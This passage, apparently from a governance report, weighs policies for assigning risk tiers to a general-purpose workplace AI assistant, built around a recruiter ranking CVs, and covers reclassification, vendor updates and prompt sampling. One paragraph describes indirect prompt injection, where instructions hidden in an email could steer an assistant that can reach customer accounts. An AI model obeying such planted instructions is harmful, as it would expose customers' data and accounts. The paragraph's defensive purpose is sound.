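|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every use | 200 × 40 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Correct tier for every use | 10 × 40 + 190 × 2 | 780 | 0 |
| A fifth of uses unregistered, in proportion | 8 × 40 + 152 × 2 | 624 | 2 |
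| A fifth unregistered, including half of the high-risk uses | 5 × 40 + 155 × 2 | 510 | 5 |

Tiering by use saves about 90% of the review hours if the firm knows every use and rates it correctly. When a fifth of the uses go unregistered, two high-risk uses run without a full review. Review time also falls by another 156 hours, so a manager who looked only at the review budget would think the process had improved.

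The last row may be more realistic than the one above it. Registering a high-risk use leads to a 40-hour review and probably a delay, so staff have more reason to keep quiet about it than about a harmless one.

The firm could use some of the hours it saves to look for missing uses. If it spent 500 hours interviewing departments and sampling prompts, and found them all, the total would be 1,280 hours, still less than a sixth of the time needed to review everything in full. The example leaves out the harm a missed use could do, which might matter more than the hours.

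The baseline rules are the only protection for people affected by an unregistered use, so a firm should design them for more than meeting notes. A rule against entering personal data about applicants or customers would hardly restrict the note-takers and would cover the recruiter.

### A high tier until the firm knows the uses

Under the second policy, the intake team marks the assistant "high, provisional" and gives it a full review. The team lowers the tier once the firm can describe the uses and finds that they carry little risk.

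Few organisations seem to document this policy for a whole tool. The nearest example is OMB's presumption that certain uses are high-impact until an official documents otherwise, but that presumption applies to known uses, such as screening job applicants. Approving an assistant for "general productivity" identifies no specific use, so an official has no comparable presumption to rebut.

Under this policy, the reviewers wouldn't know what to test. MAS found that banks generally matched their tests to the outcome a model was supposed to support. A bank might, for example, check a fraud model's alerts against known cases of fraud. No such test exists for "general productivity". NIST warns that the variety of uses complicates testing before deployment, and that current tests may not match the settings in which people use generative AI. A 40-hour review could cover security, privacy and general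 accuracy without examining whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly.

A firm may also find it hard to decide when to end the provisional high tier, because it never learns every use of a general-purpose tool. The high tier could become permanent by default. The firm could also lower it after seeing only harmless summaries for a few months, and a recruiter could then start pasting CVs into the tool.

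A supporter of the policy could reply that the firm should lower the tier only for registered uses and keep the tool itself in the high tier. That avoids the problem, but it makes the policy a stricter version of the first one.

A provisional high tier makes more sense for a short pilot. The firm might give the assistant to 30 people from different departments for three months, tell them that reviewers will read their prompts, and use what it learns to write the baseline rules. The 30 should include a recruiter.

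### A closed list of uses

The third policy is to approve particular uses, such as summarising meetings and searching company documents, and forbid any other use until someone applies to add it.

The inventories MAS reviewed contain much of what a firm would need for this. They generally record the approved scope of use, the jurisdiction and any waivers, which are permissions to depart from the bank's normal rules. NIST suggests that acceptable-use policies also define the kinds of queries an application should refuse.

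With a closed list, the recruiter's ranking breaks a rule, so the firm has clear grounds to stop it. But the rule doesn't make ranking applicants any harder, and it gives staff who knowingly break it a reason to hide what they are doing. The firm could then end up knowing less about how its staff use the model than under the first policy. If the list includes a broad entry such as "comparing documents", the recruiter can also reasonably argue that it covers ranking CVs.

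The list also hinders useful work. In the invented example, a firm that approved 50 of the 190 lower-risk uses would forbid the other 140 to stop ten high-risk ones.

The firm can reduce this drawback by deciding quickly on additions to the closed list, perhaps within a few days of a two-hour light review. It could also limit the list to departments where a bad use would do the most harm, such as human resources and lending. A closed list probably works better there than across a whole company.

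### The worst foreseeable use

Under the fourth policy, reviewers set the tier by the most harmful thing people might plausibly do with the tool. Microsoft comes close to this when it asks its development teams whether use or misuse of a system could affect someone's life opportunities. The European Commission's draft presumption for broadly marketed systems can have a similar effect on an assistant's legal category.

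This policy puts nearly every general-purpose assistant in the high tier, along with the recruiter's ranking, before anyone has thought of that use. If each use then inherits the tool's tier, the firm in the invented example has to spend the full 8,000 hours. ASIFMA makes a related objection to the draft MAS guidelines, arguing that blanket requirements would hold back low-risk tools.

The policy becomes more useful if the firm applies it to each group of users instead of the whole tool. The firm can easily foresee that recruiters will use an assistant to compare applicants, but warehouse planners are much less likely to do so. It could therefore give the human resources licences a high tier and the warehouse licences a lower one. Reviewers would still miss some uses, since a warehouse manager may also choose between job candidates.

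Even a firm that rejects the policy should probably ask at intake about a model's worst foreseeable use. The answer can help the firm choose which data to block and which staff to train, even if it doesn't set the tier.

### Capability and access

The fifth policy sets the tier by what the system can do, which data and tools it can reach, and how far it can act without a person. GSA largely defines its three tiers this way, and banks in Singapore count autonomy as one part of an AI's risk. NIST recommends that inventory entries for generative AI include "access modes", which for the firm's assistant would mean the chat window and the connection engineers use.

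The main advantage is that these facts are available at intake. A reviewer can check the settings to see whether the assistant can open customer accounts, without predicting what staff will ask it to do.

Some risks also depend more on what a model can access than on what it is used for. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model is likely to read, such as an email or a web page. According to NIST, security researchers have shown that such attacks can steal private data or run malicious code remotely. If an assistant summarises incoming email and can also open customer accounts, an attacker might reach the accounts through an email, even if the firm never uses the assistant for lending. A tier based only on the assistant's use, summarising email, would not account for the risk created by its access to customer accounts.

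But a tier based only on access would be too low for the recruiter, whose chat window has no connections and can't act on its own. The firm could instead use access to set a minimum tier. A system that can change customer records would get at least a medium tier whatever its use, and a serious use could raise it.

### The five policies in the worked example

The table applies each policy to the assistant that the firm approved for meeting summaries.

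| Policy | At intake | Recruiter ranks applicants | Engineers build the credit application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, then register uses | Baseline for the tool, low for summaries | High if registered, otherwise baseline controls only | High once registered |
| Provisional high tier | High | High, unless the firm has already lowered the tier | High, unless the firm has already lowered the tier |
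| Closed list | Summaries approved | Forbidden but still possible | Forbidden until the firm approves it |
| Worst foreseeable use | High | High, but perhaps never tested for hiring | High, but perhaps never tested for lending |
| Capability and access | Low for the chat window | Still low | High, because it reads accounts and makes decisions |

Most of these policies handle the credit application better than the recruiter's ranking. Two of them may already give the ranking a high tier, but that doesn't help applicants much if nobody has tested the ranking. The use would get the right review if it were registered, but that depends on the recruiter.

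The first policy seems the best starting point, because it is the only one that leads to a review of the actual use without treating every use as dangerous. A firm can cover some of the policy's weaknesses by borrowing from the others, such as by setting a minimum tier based on access and keeping a closed list for human resources and lending. An agent with broad access might start in a provisional high tier during a pilot.

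### Technical limits and written ones

A written prohibition works only if staff know about it, recognise that it applies and choose to follow it. A technical limit doesn't depend on staff in this way, but it can restrict only what software can control or detect. This difference matters most when a policy uses a closed list.

| Limit | Effect on the credit application | Effect on the recruiter's ranking |
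|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | Engineers may see it when they ask for access | Depends on the recruiter |
| Blocked data sources | Stops it until someone grants access to the accounts | Little, because the recruiter can paste in CVs |
| Role-based access | Only approved engineers can call the model from a program | Works if recruiters have no chat window or a restricted one |
| Disabled tools | The assistant can't approve or refuse credit in the firm's systems | None, because a ranking is only text |

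For the credit application, the firm can make access depend on registration. It could issue keys to the model only to applications with an inventory number, and the team that runs the customer database could ask for the same number before opening a connection. The engineers would then have to register the use before their application would work. MAS describes a similar practice at a few banks, which use their inventory systems to set checkpoints at different stages of an AI's life. Most of the banks MAS looked at had inventory software, but a small number still used spreadsheets, which go out of date more easily and can't track approvals automatically.

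None of this stops the recruiter, who needs the CVs for work and can copy them into any text box. The firm could withdraw the assistant from human resources, but then recruiters couldn't use it for their meetings. The firm might do better to give them a tool that accepts only meeting recordings and returns a summary in a fixed format. They could still record an interview and use the summary to judge a candidate, but could not paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten.

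Some firms already build narrower assistants. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes CodeBuddy, a bank's in-house coding assistant. The bank introduced it in phases, with strict data controls and human oversight. A narrow purpose still leaves some room for serious uses. For instance, a programmer could presumably ask a coding assistant to write a script that scores borrowers.

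The firm could also filter what people type or instruct the assistant to refuse certain requests. A filter that looks for names and addresses might stop a CV, but it would also stop a letter thanking a supplier, and the recruiter could get around it by deleting the names. An instruction to refuse to "rank applicants" might not cover a request to say which of five people best fits a job description. These measures are weaker than a missing connection, but they are useful as warnings because a recruiter whose prompt is blocked learns that the use needs approval. Banks can find more in a handbook on guardrails for generative AI that the Association of Banks in Singapore published in March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

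A firm can also base its rules on data instead of uses, as HHS does for ChatGPT. MAS found that a few banks required approval for high-risk uses of data, such as giving a third party access to internal data, monitoring employees or collecting biometric data to identify people. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a vendor's assistant may be giving a third party access to internal data, so a rule like this could require approval without anyone having to decide whether ranking them is a new use.

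Limits that are too tight can increase risk. If the firm's assistant refuses every document with a name in it, the recruiter may turn to a free chatbot on a personal phone, where the firm has no controls and no records. A firm that blocks a common task should offer an approved way to do it, such as hiring software that it has tested for bias.

Whether a technical limit should lower the tier depends on the kind of limit. If the firm has never connected the assistant to customer accounts, the assistant can't read them, and a tier based on access can reflect that. If the firm has connected it and relies on a filter to keep it out, the filter is a control that could fail. An inherent risk rating should ignore the filter, while a residual rating can count it. Recording both ratings would show the firm how much it relies on the filter.

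The firm also needs to know who can change these limits. An administrator might connect the assistant to the applicant database because one team asked, or a vendor might add a tool in an update and enable it by default. The written approval would still cover only meeting summaries, but the assistant could do much more.

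## When do organisations reclassify, and what do they report?

An intake team sets a tier using the facts it has at the time. When those facts change, the tier changes only if somebody notices the change, realises that the inventory entry is out of date and asks for a new assessment.

Official guidance tends to be clearer about when to reassess a use than about how to find out that it has changed. Under DTA's *Basic information*, Australian agencies review an assessment when a use case enters a new life-cycle stage, or when its scope, function or operational context changes significantly. They may also schedule regular reviews. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* calls for risk management from when a use is identified until it is retired, because AI systems keep changing and have no "final version" to check. Using a meeting assistant to rank applicants would surely count as a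 significant change of scope, but someone would have to report it.

### Who would notice?

| Reason to reassess | Who would probably notice | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, audience or data source | The user or a manager | Attestation, prompt sampling | A new use that needs only a new prompt |
| New tools or more autonomy | IT or security staff | Access requests, usage logs | A feature the vendor turns on by default |
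| Vendor's model update | Procurement staff or engineers | Vendor notices, contract renewal, repeated tests | A change the vendor considers immaterial |
| Incident or complaint | Help desk or legal staff | Incident records | Harm to people who don't know AI was involved |
| Change of law | Compliance staff | Search of the inventory | Uses that nobody registered |
| Fixed review date | The entry's owner | Attestation | Uses the owner doesn't know about |

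The Singapore banks described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* often made their model-risk teams responsible for identifying AI, for example by setting up attestations or deciding disputed cases. But the owner who signs the attestation for a chat assistant may work in IT and may never have seen a recruiter use it.

A firm would probably learn more by asking department heads specific questions. A manager can easily answer no to "Has the use of this tool changed?" but one who has seen the rankings is more likely to mention them if asked, "Has anyone in your team used it to compare people?"

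New tools and permissions leave clearer records than new prompts do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes products that give agents verifiable identities, set rules for which tools and data they may use, and log their actions. With such records, a security team could find the day an agent first opened a customer account, but the recruiter's session would still look normal.

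Performance monitoring has a similar gap. All the banks in the Singapore review monitored their AI closely after deployment, and some had thresholds for both early warnings and retraining. These checks suit a fraud model, which should receive only transactions. If someone fed it CVs, the change in its inputs would be obvious, but a general-purpose assistant has no normal input against which to detect such a change.

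MAS mentions that banks closely monitored usage patterns and outputs during pilots of generative AI, partly to check that people stayed within the pilot's limited scope. A firm could continue this monitoring after the pilot in departments where a new use would matter most, such as human resources.

An incident can reveal that a model has a fault or that it is in the wrong tier. MAS found that most banks tracked incidents through to a resolution, which might mean retraining the model, redeveloping it or taking it out of service. The person handling an incident could also check the tier. A wrong name in meeting notes may need only a correction, but an applicant's complaint about a ranking would show that the inventory is missing a use. A lack of complaints proves little, because rejected applicants rarely know how an employer compared them.

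A fixed review date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but organisations often review their low-risk AI least. The banks MAS studied revalidated critical AI more often and more intensively. If a firm reviews high-tier entries every year and low-tier entries every three years, the recruiter could rank applicants for almost three years before the assistant's next review. The firm could avoid this by considering the tool's range of possible uses when it sets the date. GSA re-registers all its production systems every year.

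A change of law is easier to handle because, if staff have registered their uses, the firm already knows what those uses are. Before the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a compliance officer could search the inventory for uses in hiring and lending. The search would find the credit application but would miss any ranking that staff hadn't registered.

### Reading what staff type

Sampling prompts is the most direct way to find the recruiter's ranking. It is also intrusive, because the sample may include an employee's questions to the assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

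In the EU, an employer that reads its employees' prompts needs a legal basis under data protection law, must tell them about the monitoring and may collect only what is necessary. Consent is rarely a sound basis, since employees can't easily refuse. In Germany, works councils also have a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employer that had read an employee's messages. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't adequately protected the employee's privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer gave prior notice of the monitoring. Private employers in the United States generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems, although some states require notice and federal labour law restricts surveillance of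 workers who organise.

A small random sample is also likely to miss a rare use. Suppose HR staff write 2% of a firm's prompts, and one in 100 of those asks for a ranking of applicants. Across the firm, that is one prompt in 5,000. If reviewers read 500 prompts chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one ranking is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 10%

If they take all 500 prompts from HR, the chance is:

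1 − (1 − 1/100)^500 ≈ 99%

The HR sample is much more effective, but reviewers are also most likely to read about illness, pay and grievances there. The firm could use software to sort prompts into broad topics and report only departmental totals. This protects people less in a small department, because a total for three recruiters reveals nearly as much as a report on each of them.

The check would be easier to justify if the firm announced it in advance, looked only for prompts that compare people and promptly deleted the rest. The firm should also decide beforehand how to treat someone who reports a new use, because if the first recruiter to admit to ranking CVs gets a warning, the others will have a reason not to report what they do.

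### From the first CV to a new tier

Suppose the firm's inventory lists the assistant in the low tier for summarising meetings. One recruiter starts using it to rank applicants, colleagues soon do the same, and the department ranks an average of 300 people a month with it.

| Date | Event | Who could notice | How it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A recruiter pastes in CVs and asks for the best ten | The recruiter | The tool is approved, and this is only another prompt |
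| 1 April | The recruiter shares the prompt with colleagues | The HR manager | The manager sees a useful way to save time |
| 1 June | The assistant's entry comes up for review | The entry's owner | The owner works in IT and doesn't ask HR |
| 1 August | The vendor replaces the model | The team that tests updates | The team tests only meeting summaries |
| 1 November | HR asks for a link to the applicant database | The database team | HR gives the purpose as "reporting" |

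If the database team asks what the link is for, the firm discovers the rankings after eight months and about 2,400 applicants. If the owner had asked HR in June, the firm would have discovered them after about 900 applicants. If the recruiters had kept pasting in CVs by hand, there would have been no access request in November for the database team to question.

Once the firm knows about the rankings, it should pause them and have the intake team give them a separate inventory entry. The team puts this entry in the high tier because the rankings affect who gets a job, and tests the assistant on past applications before anyone uses it to rank applicants again. Meeting summaries can stay in the low tier. In the EU, the firm should also check whether allowing the rankings would make it the system's legal provider.

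The firm also needs to consider the people already ranked. If a job is still open, a recruiter could reread the rejected CVs without the ranking. It may be too late to do this for filled jobs, which is a good reason to record when a use began as well as when the firm discovered it.

If the firm forbids the rankings instead, the inventory should record the use as refused, and someone should check a month later that the recruiters have stopped.

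### A new model under the old name

The August update in this example could easily have happened without the firm knowing. Fintech News Singapore, a trade publication, describes the problem in its account of the handbook that the MindForge consortium published with MAS in March 2026. A model may behave differently six months after a firm evaluated it, because the vendor has retrained it or changed its guardrails. Vendors can also add AI to products that had none when the firm bought them.

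The handbook recommends asking vendors whether their products contain or connect to AI, particularly when a contract is up for renewal. Because renewal may be years away, the trade publication also suggests a contract clause that requires notice of new AI features, significant retraining and changes in data handling. It says most vendors would accept such a clause if asked, but gives no evidence.

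Most of the banks MAS reviewed had arrangements for vendors to tell them about new versions, but a vendor might still not announce changes it considered immaterial. The vendor has to make that judgement for all its customers at once. For example, a change in how the model weighs employment gaps might hardly affect the average customer but still alter which candidates a recruiter shortlists.

An update should usually reopen the tests rather than the tier, because a new model doesn't necessarily change the task, the people affected or the weight of the output. But the old test results are evidence about a model the firm no longer uses. Suppose the firm had registered both uses before August and now repeats its tests:

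| Subject | Tier | What the firm finds after the update | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Low | Two errors in 50 summaries, the same as before | Keep the tier and the approval |
| Applicant ranking | High | Only six of the previous top ten are still in the top ten | Keep the tier, but suspend the approval until further tests |
| The assistant itself | Baseline | It can now send email and remember earlier conversations | Reassess the tier |

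A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the change in the ranking may not come from the update. If the old version usually kept nine of its top ten from one run to the next, an overlap of six after the update is probably a real change. If it usually kept six, the update may have changed little, and the firm should never have relied on the ranking. The overlap also doesn't show which version is fairer, so the firm would still have to test the new one for accuracy and bias.

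The assistant's new abilities are a better reason to reconsider its tier. An assistant that can send email may act on a mistake before anyone sees it, and one with memory may carry an applicant's details into a later conversation. Microsoft writes that the risk of agents increasingly depends on how developers combine models and tools and set permissions, and on how behaviour changes through use and memory. It has refined its policies for systems that remember their interactions with users.

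A better model can also raise the risk of a use by encouraging people to rely on it more. A recruiter who knew the old version made mistakes might have read all 60 CVs for a job, but after the update read only the ten it ranked highest. The ranking would then have more influence over who gets an interview. Reliance is one of the factors Singapore's banks consider when they rate AI, so this change could justify a higher tier even if the test results had improved.

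After an update, it makes more sense to repeat tests automatically where possible and have people reassess the high-tier uses and any new capabilities than to have them reassess every use. Reassessing every use would be simple and wouldn't depend on anyone judging which changes matter, but in the earlier example of a firm with 200 uses, a two-hour check of each would take 400 hours. Four updates a year would take 1,600 hours, about twice the 780 hours the firm needed to review all its uses at the correct tier.

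The banks MAS reviewed also varied their checks by the kind of change. A fundamental change to a model's architecture or training technique might require thorough revalidation, while retraining on newer data might need only a performance check. Some banks let certain models, such as those for detecting fraud, update themselves, but defined in advance what could change automatically. With a closed assistant, the vendor decides what changes automatically, and the customer may not know which kind of change the vendor has made.

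Engineers who call a model from their own program have more control over its version than people who use the chat window. They can often choose a fixed version and keep the credit application on it until they have tested the next one, while chat users usually get whichever version the vendor supplies that day. Even a fixed version is temporary, because vendors eventually retire old models.

Large platforms review new models themselves. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the releases the company reviewed in 2024 included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. These reviews may catch faults that a small customer would miss, but Microsoft can't test a model on a customer's old job applications.

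### What banks report

In a mid-2024 review, MAS found that most of the selected banks had processes for checking whether their AI's risk ratings were still appropriate, and that banks periodically reviewed changes in scope and usage. They also reconsidered the rating method, for example by updating a measure of financial impact when the business had changed.

As described, this process is close to what a firm with a general-purpose assistant needs. But MAS was collecting good practices, so its review is weak evidence of how typical they are or how well they work. MAS reports that "most" or "a few" banks follow a practice, but not how often a bank's own review changed a tier. Generative AI was still at an early stage in these banks, which mainly used it to assist staff. A process that worked for a few hundred purpose-built models may work less well when thousands of employees can each find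 new uses for a chat assistant.

The review informed the guidelines that MAS drafted in November 2025. A law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists monitoring and change management among the controls that institutions should apply in proportion to the risk. Since the final guidelines don't require these controls until October 2028, published evidence of how institutions apply them may not appear for years.

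ASIFMA asked MAS to consider covering only AI that an institution procures, and to leave out AI that suppliers use in their own operations or to deliver a service. It argued that so many suppliers now use AI that institutions couldn't meaningfully apply every expectation to all of them. That is a fair practical point, but a supplier's new model can harm a bank's customers whether or not the bank chose it. CNA reports that the final guidelines keep institutions accountable for AI in third-party services.

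The MindForge handbooks give institutions more guidance in the meantime. According to Linklaters, they recommend reviews before and after deployment. Fintech News Singapore adds that institutions should consider revisiting their evaluation when a product's use goes beyond its original scope. DBS describes its own process in one of the consortium's case studies, but Singapore Law Watch's summary gives no figures for changed ratings.

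### Reviews counted, tiers not counted

Technology companies publish more about their processes than about the results. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023), a public guide from the German business software company SAP, covers prohibited and high-risk cases, the company's assessment process and each stage of an AI product's life from ideation to operations. SAP updated the handbook in May 2026, and version 3.0 of its *Global AI Ethics Policy* (SAP, 2022) took effect on 15 June 2026. A new internal policy can be as good a reason to reassess old entries as a new law, since a use that was acceptable under the previous version may no longer be.

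Microsoft reports that from July 2025 to June 2026 it supported more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which are cases that meet its internal triggers for closer attention, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases concerned agents. About 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers, which suggests that many serious uses appear only when someone adapts a general product for a particular organisation.

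These figures work out to an average of almost nine sensitive-use reviews a week at Microsoft. They count only reviews, so they don't show how many cases moved to a stricter or lighter category, or how many the reviewers refused. Most of the work described is review before release, so the reviewers may not learn of a new use that a customer finds for a released product.

Few firms, if any, seem to publish how many of their inventory entries changed tier after intake. The closest thing to a count is Brookings' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 US federal inventories, though some of the changes it found resulted from OMB's new definition. Those changes also wouldn't include a chatbot that staff had started using for hiring if its inventory entry hadn't been updated.

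Firms could produce such a count with little work. DTA asks agencies to record the date of each review of an assessment and summarise what changed as a result. A firm that kept the same history could count the changes at the end of the year.

The total alone would not show whether a firm had reviewed its uses. Suppose two firms each have 200 registered uses, and in one year the first raises the tier of 12 while the second raises none. The second firm's uses may be stable, or it may never have reviewed them. It would help if firms also reported how many entries they reviewed, what prompted each change and how long the use had been running before they found it. In the worked example, the firm would report one new high-tier use, discovered through an access request after eight months.

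### How far use spreads

AI companies can see patterns of use that their customers can't. Microsoft analysed aggregated, de-identified Copilot data and found that health-related queries dominated use on mobile devices. Nearly one in five health-related conversations involved someone assessing personal symptoms. Few intake forms for an office assistant would list that use, though HHS's list for ChatGPT includes something close to it.

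The Copilot finding shows that people readily use a general-purpose assistant for much more than drafting and search. It is weaker evidence about the workplace, because Microsoft discusses it in the context of personal advice and consumer products, and people may use an assistant differently on their own phones. It also doesn't show how often employees use an assistant to judge other people, which matters more for a risk tier than the overall variety of uses. An AI company could publish totals for such uses among its business customers, as long as no employer could be identified.

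Surveys of unapproved AI use, often called "shadow AI", do not fill the gap because the term covers several different problems. An employee may use a free chatbot the firm never approved, or put an approved assistant to an unapproved use. Fintech News Singapore also applies the term to AI that a vendor adds to existing software, which staff may not know they are using. The recruiter could truthfully answer no to a survey that asked only about unapproved tools.

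The answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email may count the same as someone who uses it every day to rank applicants. Staff who fear punishment may deny using it. A company that sells software for finding unapproved AI benefits from a high figure. Before relying on a figure, a reader should check the wording of the question, how the company chose its respondents and whether the figure refers to people, tools or uses.

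A firm can get more useful answers by asking its staff, in a short anonymous survey, what they last used the assistant for, whose information they entered and what they did with the result. Unlike prompt sampling, a survey wouldn't require anyone to read private conversations. If the firm had asked HR these questions in April, it might have learned about the rankings seven months before the access request.
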